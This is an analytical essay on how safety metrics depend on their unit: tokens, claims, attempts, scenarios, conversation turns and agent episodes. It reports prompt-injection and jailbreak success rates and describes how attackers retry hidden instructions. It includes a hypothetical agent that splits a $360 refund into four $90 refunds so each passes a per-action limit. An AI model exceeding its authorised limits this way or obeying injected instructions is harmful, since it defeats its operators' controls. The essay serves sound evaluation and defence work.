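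A refusal rate per response could not reveal this. Refusals tend to begin with a stock phrase, and a model that has written one will usually carry on refusing, since that is how such texts continue. Counting refusals would therefore give the same score to a model that had learned only to begin with a refusal and to one that would also stop partway through a harmful answer. The two differ only in responses that have already begun to comply, which are rare in an ordinary test set.

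Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so Qi and colleagues designed a training loss that limits changes to the model's probabilities at the early positions in a response, where most of the safety behaviour was. This makes the existing protection harder to remove but does not extend it deeper into the response.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) attempted the second task with a training schedule called Staged-Competence. The paper measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses at each position up to 128. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large as with a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method, so the gain extended beyond the opening tokens. However, the 200 responses resembled the training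 data, and results on unfamiliar kinds of harm could be weaker.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) distinguishes harmful from harmless responses using a signal the model already has. It inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and reads the model's internal state at that point. The two kinds of response were easier to tell apart at this marker than at the last token the model had generated, and the separation grew as the response went on. Repeating this check during a response would give a developer evidence about points within it, which a single check of the finished text doesn't provide.

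### Factual errors per claim and per response

A token is usually too small to grade for factual accuracy. "Paris" is neither true nor false until it is part of a statement, so graders split a response into claims and check each one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports errors both per claim and per response, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access did the grading. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third, assuming that the error rate pools the claims from all responses. The other figures come from OpenAI's chart.

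| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Implied incorrect claims per response | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 4.8% |

The reasoning model o3 was slightly more accurate per claim than GPT-4o, but more of its responses contained a major error. Part of the reason is that o3 made more claims per response. Its responses therefore contained about 11% more incorrect claims than GPT-4o's, despite the lower error rate.

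The two rates also differ in which errors they count. The rate per claim counts minor and major errors, while the rate per response counts only responses with at least one major error. If o3's errors had been independent and any error had counted, about 70% of its responses would have failed. The actual figure of 22% is lower because minor errors don't count, and perhaps also because errors cluster in certain responses. The chart doesn't give enough information to separate the two effects. A larger share of o3's errors may also have been major, which would contribute to the reversal regardless of length.

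The reversal is also small. The models differ by 0.2 percentage points per claim and 1.4 points per response, and the grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. This evidence is too weak to conclude that either model is more truthful. The improvement in gpt-5-thinking is far larger, but its size also depends on the unit. OpenAI reports a 65% reduction per claim and a 78% reduction per response compared with o3.

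There is a good case for measuring errors per claim rather than per response. A rate per response penalises a model for giving more information, even if the extra claims are as reliable as the rest, so a model could improve its score by saying less. The rate per claim is also more useful to someone who looks up a single date. But a model can lower its rate per claim by padding. If one of a response's five claims is false, adding five trivial truths reduces the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting the false claim. A lawyer who files the whole response with a court needs the rate per response.

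A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again reported both rates, but this time both included any factual error, so they no longer differed in the severity of the errors they counted. A reader who also knew the average number of claims per response could work out how far errors cluster, as with the bad responses in the chatbot log.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two updated models, had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three prompt sets. OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The rates therefore don't estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, and they aren't comparable with the 2025 chart.

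OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the following month, drops the rate per claim. For conversations that users had flagged, it reports whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user complained about. The second measure checks only whether a newer model repeats one known mistake by an older model, so a longer answer doesn't increase the number of errors it can count.

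## One attempt or many attempts

Because a model draws each response at random, it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Testers who play the attacker therefore have to decide how many tries to allow. They usually report an attack success rate, which is more often the share of harmful goals the attacker reached than the share of attacks that worked. Each goal may have taken one attempt or several hundred.

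Suppose a tester has ten goals and two attacks, and tries each attack once on each goal. Attack A succeeds on goals 1 to 5, and attack B succeeds on goals 5 to 7. Eight of the 20 attempts succeed (40%), the better attack succeeds on five of the ten goals (50%), and the two attacks together reach seven of the ten (70%). Researchers call each of these percentages an attack success rate. Even the more specific label "Top-1" is ambiguous. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found one paper that used it for the share of goals reached by at least one attack, and another that used it for the share reached by the best single attack.

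The paper mainly argues that an attack success rate estimates a probability, and that the rule for combining attempts is part of that probability's definition. Two rates are comparable only if their rules match and each test measures its own quantity accurately. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

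The paper's main case comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that their method of getting past safety training scored 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, while an established rival scored 0.31. For their own method, they drew 392 responses to each prompt, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a success if a judge found that response harmful. For the rival, they drew a single response. A prompt that produces a harmful response only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 draws, so the number of draws alone could account for a gap of this size. The rival might still be the weaker method, but these two scores don't show whether it is. A fairer test would also give the rival 392 attempts at each prompt.

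Huang and colleagues sampled responses under 49 different settings and attributed their success rate to the settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reran the experiment and found that most settings barely changed the success rate for single responses. The rate rose substantially when one success in 49 responses was enough, and it rose most under settings that spread the chance of success over more prompts.

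A second rerun used 160 prompts from a large comparison of 17 methods by Chu and colleagues. Repeating the unmodified prompts 50 times scored 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat, then considered one of the safest models. Chu and colleagues had measured 0.31 on that model with one response per prompt, which matches the rival's score above only by coincidence. Their strongest method scored 0.88 with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are too close to rank. Anyone who credits a method with a result from 50 attempts should first show that the method beats plain repetition.

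Some of the 160 "harmful" prompts aren't dangerous requests, so the 0.83 doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help on 83% of dangerous requests. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. According to the paper, answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a perfectly safe model will have a reported success rate of 39% after 50 attempts per goal.

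### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Developers now publish some results at several attempt counts, particularly for prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in a web page, email or file, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey it.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has two charts for this benchmark, one covering only hidden instructions and the other also including attacks by the user, and the figures could come from either.

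For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic switched to a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they worked on several models. Each scenario is one task with one harmful action the attacker wants, so it corresponds to a goal. The last column below shows what the composition formula predicts from the single-attempt rate if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

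| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, as expected if some goals are much easier to reach than others. For Opus 4.5, the difference is small at ten attempts and very large at a hundred. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two Opus 4.5 figures predicts 85% at a hundred attempts, which is still far too high. This suggests that there is a sizeable group of goals that hardly any attack in the pool could reach. No test with ten attempts would have revealed this group.

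The attempt count also changes how far apart two models look. At 15 attempts, an attacker is ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, as against Opus 5. At one attempt the ratio is about 15, though it could be between 12 and 21 because Opus 5's 0.2% success rate is rounded. Opus 5 resists attacks much better at both counts, and a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic ran the Claude models without additional safeguards and the other companies' models on their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison probably isn't biased in Claude's favor.

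Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced the Claude figures at both attempt counts. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' tests was less careful. It listed 63.0% at 100 attempts for Opus 4.5 and "not published" for OpenAI's models. It also labelled the 4.7% a coding result, although the card's coding figures, with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons before it acts), are 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. A developer that publishes results for many attempts gives critics a larger number to cite than a competitor that publishes results for only one.

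### Per attempt and per scenario

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports two rates for each of several tests. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the others. All the results below are with extended thinking.

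| Test | Model and safeguards | Per attempt | Per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8, without | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8, with | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 4.7, without | 2.34% | 60.0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 4.8, without | 7.03% | 57.5% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 4.8, without | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 4.8, with | 5.11% | 57.1% |

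In the browser test, the safeguards cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 63 per attempt, but by a factor of 16 per scenario. Without safeguards, attackers who succeeded at least once succeeded in about five of ten attempts. With safeguards, about six attempts succeeded across five scenarios, so most of those scenarios had only one success.

In the coding results, Opus 4.7 was three times as robust as Opus 4.8 per attempt, but it failed in 24 of the 40 scenarios and Opus 4.8 failed in 23. A difference of one scenario is negligible, so the two models seem about equally exposed to an attacker with 200 tries, though Opus 4.8 seems considerably more exposed to an attacker with one.

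In the computer-use test, the safeguards appear to help when results are measured per attempt but hurt when they are measured per scenario. Anthropic explains that each of the 14 scenarios is worth 7.1 percentage points, and that a single scenario went from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1. The per-scenario rate rises as much as it would if that scenario had gone from 0 successes to 200, so one success can change the rate sharply when there are few scenarios.

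The card heads the coding and computer-use columns "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", which is slightly misleading. The later card for Opus 5 reprints the 7.03% under the heading "Attempts" and defines it as the fraction of all attempts that succeeded. The figure is therefore an average over 8,000 attempts, not the success rate of a first attempt. An attacker that learns as it goes would presumably succeed less often on its first attempt than on average.

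Press reports on Opus 4.8 mostly quoted the lower, per-attempt rates. The 31 percent in VentureBeat's headline is the browser rate per attempt; the rate per scenario is 62.8%. The article's coding figures are also per attempt, at 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them, compared with 57.5% and 37.5% per scenario. The article does call the 7.03% a rate for single attempts, but the headline says an agent was hijacked 31 percent of the time without specifying whether that means attempts or scenarios. An earlier VentureBeat article, on Opus 4.6, reported that attacks through a graphical interface had a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

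Other figures are rates per attack, though they can look like rates per scenario. In a post on its browser defences, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, from a test that gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The 1.4% is a share of the attacks the model encountered, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk.

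When no attack succeeds, the success rate is zero whether attempts or scenarios are counted, but the unit still determines how strong the evidence is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, turned on. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 3.7% of attempts and in 11 scenarios. If the 129 scenarios are independent, zero failures gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate per scenario. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would give a bound ten times as tight, but the ten attempts on each scenario are too similar to justify that assumption.

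### When one attempt is enough

The usual argument for single-attempt figures is that typical users don't retry. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction reads the answer and acts on it, so the risk to them is the chance that this one answer is bad. The argument works only when the failure is an accident from the user's point of view, because a user who wants a forbidden answer has good reason to ask again.

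In prompt injection, the attacker retries rather than the user, and the right figure depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose 100,000 agents read a public web page containing a hidden instruction. If the instruction works on 0.2% of them, it hijacks 200 on average, however the failures cluster. The rate per attempt is therefore what matters to an attacker who doesn't care whose agent it is, but an attacker who is after one particular company's agent, and can send it a new email every day, cares about the rate per scenario.

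Anthropic argues that real attackers usually get fewer chances than its tests allow, because they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and each further attempt makes detection more likely. This seems right for an attacker working against a monitored company account, but the argument is weaker for one who can first practise on a private copy of the same product.

Single-attempt figures also take fewer runs to produce. Trying 40 scenarios once each takes 40 runs, while trying each one 200 times takes 8,000. A rate per attempt also doesn't automatically rise with the tester's budget, so companies with different budgets can compare results, provided they use the same attacks.

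The stability of these figures depends on which scenarios are tested. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Repeating the test on the same scenarios would probably give a similar figure, but omitting that one scenario would have given a success rate of zero.

Rates from human attackers have another problem, because they depend on when people give up. In the bug bounty that Anthropic ran for Opus 4.8, the success rate was a share of all attempts, and each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model. A participant who succeeds on the fiftieth try adds one success and 50 attempts, so persistent attackers can lower the rate while breaking more scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a public competition in which 8,648 of 272,000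 attempts succeeded. Success rates per model ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and all 13 models proved vulnerable.

A single-attempt rate is most useful when the attacker will make far fewer attempts than a success typically takes. For Opus 5 on the newer benchmark, each attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, so by the union bound the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is at most about 3%. Testing repeated attempts would add little to that. In the coding test, 200 attempts at 0.56% each could have broken as many as all 40 scenarios, and only repeated testing could show that they broke 13.

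Developers could avoid choosing a count by publishing the number of successes in each scenario. If c of n attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the one vulnerable scenario in the Opus 5 computer-use test, c is about 15 and n is 200, so ten attempts would succeed 55% of the time. Averaged over all 14 scenarios, that is 3.9%, which falls between the published 0.54% per attempt and 7.1% per scenario. The formula assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter, so it suits a fixed list of attacks better than an attacker who learns from each failure. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes, outsiders usually can't make such conversions afterwards, because the published results aren't detailed enough.

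### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Allowing more attempts helps much less if they all come from an old list of attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate near zero in Anthropic's previous automated browser test. The company then had professional testers look for new attacks in more complex web environments, and these succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and 62.8% of scenarios. In coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker at first found no successful attacks on the latest models. After further training against older Claude models, it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. The more complex environments may explain some of the increase in the browser test, but in the coding test the change was to the attacker.

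An attack list also tends to be hardest on the model it was written for. The testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on other models. Opus 4.7 failed in 78.3% of scenarios, a higher rate than Opus 4.8. In the live bug bounty, where people attacked each model directly, Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.8. The two tests aren't strictly comparable because the bounty also covered tool use and coding, but the reversal is what one would expect if the list suits Opus 4.7's particular weaknesses.

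The same caution applies to the improvement in Opus 5. Its browser test appears to use the same 129 environments, since the card repeats the Opus 4.8 results, and its coding test uses an attacker tuned on earlier models. Vulnerable browser scenarios fell from 81 to 11, and much of that large drop is probably real, but an attacker working on Opus 5 itself would likely find more. Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card in July 2026.

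## Conversations and agent episodes

In a conversation, the model's input changes at every turn, unlike when an attacker repeats one prompt in a fresh window each time. The input includes everything both sides have written so far, including the model's own refusals, partial answers and mistakes, so the failure rate can change as the conversation grows.

Let hₜ be the chance that response t is bad, given that all the earlier ones were good. Then

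share of conversations that fail = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

This holds without assuming independence, but a test of single prompts measures only h₁. Two systems that start at h = 0.1% would get the same score on such a test, even if h stays constant in one and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each response in the other. In 50-response conversations, the first system would fail 4.9% of the time and the second 73%.

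### What OpenAI's tests covered

OpenAI acknowledged a problem of this kind in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

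Some scores published that month looked much more reassuring. On the standard test for disallowed content, GPT-4o had a perfect 1.000 for self-harm, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On Production Benchmarks, a newer set of multi-turn conversations, the same model scored 0.849 when users expressed an intent to harm themselves and 0.735 when they asked for instructions. OpenAI deliberately made the newer set harder, so conversation length can't explain all of the difference. Still, a reader who saw only the 1.000 would have had no reason to worry about long conversations.

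OpenAI therefore had a multi-turn test, and had already written in the GPT-5 card that the standard set no longer gave a useful signal. But its tests for emotional dependency and distress were still in development when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from new tests the company ran later. The 15 August version scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, and the 3 October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August scores are low partly by design and don't estimate how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

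The older multi-turn tests also couldn't show how often a model's own conversations go wrong, because they assessed a single response within a fixed dialogue and the model wrote none of the earlier turns. OpenAI contrasted this practice with its new simulated conversations in a 2026 system card. It explained in the GPT-5.1 card that the fixed dialogues were typically very long and already included bad behaviour by past models. They were therefore a demanding test of whether a model could recover once a conversation had gone wrong.

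In October 2025 OpenAI added to its tests a set of long conversations, drawn from real-world scenarios and selected because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models are over 95% reliable in longer conversations. It doesn't specify whether this is a share of responses or of conversations. If 95% of responses were acceptable and failures were independent, only 36% of 20-response conversations would have no unacceptable responses. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, so the reliability figure probably also depends on whose judgement the grader follows.

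In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announced simulated conversations. A simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the model's early mistakes can affect what comes later.

In May, OpenAI described a change that extends the safeguards beyond one conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation when a request would look harmless on its own. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, currently self-harm and harm to others.

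In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contain errors about the user.

### Safe first answers and unsafe later ones

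The *TAF-MED* test shows how much can change in three turns. In each of its 500 invented scenarios, a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to self-treat and asks for medication advice. The user then pursues the same goal in a different form with two follow-up questions, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. The user's messages stay the same whatever the model answers.

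Eight models produced 4,000 conversations. The unsafe response rate rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe response, 1,789 (61.4%) later contained an unsafe one. Across all 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe response.

The third column below is the union bound calculated from the first-turn rate, capped at 100%.

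| Model | First response unsafe | Three times that rate | Conversations with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 74.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 77.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
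| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 100% | 90.6% |

Four models fail more often than the worst case calculated from their first-turn failure rates, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeds it only narrowly. The union bound is sound, but it requires the failure rate at every turn, and the first turn's rate is a poor substitute for the others.

The models' ranking also changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks sixth of eight on first responses and last on whole conversations. *TAF-MED* compared first-turn failures with failures after a safe start and found that four of the 28 pairs of models swapped places. Most pairs kept their order, so first responses carry some information about later ones.

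The content of the follow-up question matters as well as the number of turns. After a safe first response, questions about what other people take drew an unsafe second response 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for questions about what to get from a pharmacy. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second response, 495 had a safe third one. A test that graded only the final response would count these 495 as successes, even though the user had already received the unsafe advice.

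GPT-4o graded all the responses, and two physicians checked 400 conversations. The grader matched the physicians' agreed labels on 94.3% of responses, but it missed some failures. It found an unsafe response in 66.0% of the checked conversations, compared with 70.5% for the physicians. The true overall rate is therefore probably a little above 71.6% for these scenarios without a system prompt. The grader was much less accurate on a middle category of responses that disclosed relevant facts without recommending anything.

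Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer conversations, with 101 messages after the opening prompt, 51 of them from the model under test. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 of these conversations for each combination of three open models and two opening prompts, one about specialised medical advice and one about building weapons.

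Between 85% and 100% of first responses were safe. By message 11, in a separate experiment that followed every branch of shorter conversations, the range was 38% to 61%. By message 101, it was 15% to 44%. These figures are shares of responses at a given depth. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe response can't be lower than the failure rate at any single depth, so it was at least 56% even for the combination with the best final score.

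The simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversations went on, while the model's responses became less safe. This suggests that the conversation history matters as well as the latest message, though a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone causes the decline. They kept each conversation going after the first unsafe response, so the later figures include both new failures and continuations of old ones.

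This evidence is weaker than that from *TAF-MED*. One automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every response, and no human checked its labels. Salmani and Lewis note that an increasingly adversarial context may affect the scoring, so part of the measured decline could come from the classifier. The 15,000 long conversations also start from only two prompts, too few to estimate how common such declines are.

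### Steps and whole tasks

An AI agent's failures compound over steps, as they did over tokens in LeCun's argument. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent and the agent cannot recover from them, it completes 61% of 50-step tasks. But it is hard to decide what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a human.

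Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each human-minute of work, known as a constant hazard. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

T is then the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested by then, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise, and took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks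 are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

Other statistical models fit about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, so a longer task is harder but need not be a longer chain of steps. Ord abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits Gus Hamilton with fitting a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter k lets the hazard rise or fall, and showing that k was below 1 for every AI model, which means the hazard falls as the task goes on. k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

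The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. Take an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks:

| Model | Chance of success | Task length for 80% success | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.5^(t/T) | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| Bradley–Terry, simplest form | T/(T + t) | 2.5 hours | 6.1 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.5^((t/T)^0.6) | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

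Ord now calls estimates of the task lengths at which AI agents succeed 99% of the time deeply uncertain. On METR's data, the Weibull curve gives lengths one-twentieth of those from METR's own curve, and there isn't enough evidence in the data to tell which is right.

A falling hazard across many tasks also doesn't mean that an agent gets safer as it works through one. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would succeed on 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 25%, and nearly all of those successes are on tasks with the longer half-life. The hazard appears to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no Weibull or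 METR-style curve can rule out a hazard that rises within a task.

Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. The task was a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. In the 24-step version, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all the steps right in 697 of 800 runs. In the 48-step version, which began with the same 24 steps, it got those 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs. A second open model did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second.

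These were arithmetic puzzles, and Zhao doesn't claim that realistic agent tasks behave the same way. But a developer who measures a per-step failure rate on short tasks and raises it to a higher power assumes that they do. Giving the first model steps 25–48 as a new task returned its error rate to about the short-task level. That suggests splitting long jobs into parts, although Zhao started the second part from the correct intermediate value, which an agent may not have.

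### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs of one task support two opposite measures. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do. With c successes in n runs, the formula given earlier for an attacker's k attempts estimates pass@k, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the counterpart for pass^k:

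C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in five runs (pass@5) is 99.99%, while the estimated chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 19%. The similar notation makes the two easy to mix up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) credits the customer-service benchmark τ-bench with introducing pass^k in 2024 and repeats its result for GPT-4o, which was 61% for success in one run and 25% for success in all eight. But it labels the second number "pass@8", which can't be right, since allowing more tries can't lower the chance of at least one success.

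Recent agents still show a gap. The figures below come from three 2026 papers: *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues), which tested business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims; *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues); and *GRADUS*, which used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The last column assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Test | Model | One run | Runs required | All succeed | If independent |
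|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Business tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | under 0.01% |
| Financial audits | Best model tested | 69.2% | 8 | 44.4% | 5.2% |
| τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 3 | 82% | 73% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 3 | 76% | 64% |

All the measured figures are well above those expected if runs were independent, because agents succeed almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using this gap to detect hidden differences between tasks or conditions shared by the runs. As with repeated attacks, the chance of at least one success is also lower than it would be if runs were independent. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs, whereas independent runs would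 have solved practically all of them.

Opus 5's lead over Kimi-K3 is nine percentage points over one run and 30 over twenty. Which figure matters depends on the use. A company that runs the same payroll job every week needs every run to succeed, while someone with a new task each time needs the single-run rate. A programmer who can test each result and discard the bad ones may need only one success. If the behaviour is harmful, the developer wants it absent from every run, because one occurrence may cause harm.

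METR's data show a similar drop in the length of tasks that agents can complete. Zhao cites an analysis in which the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time became about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average when success required completing the task in all four runs. If the agent were equally likely to fail at each moment of a task (a constant hazard), that length would be four times shorter.

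*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that success in every test run doesn't establish that an agent always succeeds. If an agent succeeds in all 20 runs of a task, the exact formula for tests without failures gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 14% on its failure rate for that task.

Both estimates also assume that each run starts afresh. Li and colleagues reset the databases between runs, but in real use a failed first attempt may already have cancelled somebody's booking, so the second attempt starts from a worse position.

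### When every action passes

Suppose a shop's rules allow an AI agent to refund a customer up to $100 without a manager's approval. A customer complains about a $360 order, and the agent issues four refunds of $90. The software checks each refund for a valid order, the right customer and an amount within the limit. All four pass, so the customer receives $360 without a manager's approval. A check that added up earlier refunds would catch this, but it would cover more than one action, and someone would have to foresee this particular way of breaking the rule.

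Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions, so they could learn little about whether the agent had done the job from checking individual actions. They compared the final state of the databases with what the task required, and a run passed only if it passed every check. This method lets agents reach the right result in different ways while catching missing or unwanted changes.

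A high rate of completed checks can also be misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines, and recommends reporting it separately for each type of requirement. Otherwise, an agent that completes 99 formatting checks but skips the only permission check would have 99% overall coverage.

Judging whole episodes takes more work per label, because a reviewer who reads an episode of 50 actions can label each action but gets only one label for the episode. By the rule of three, bounding the episode failure rate at 1% takes 300 episodes without a failure, or 15,000 actions to read. Expert tasks take even more work. Auditors spent over 1,100 hours on the 90 tasks in *FinancialAuditBench*, or about 12 hours per task, including building the fictional companies. The resulting rubrics average ten checks per document, and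 Huang and colleagues caution that a document can pass all of them and still contain errors elsewhere.

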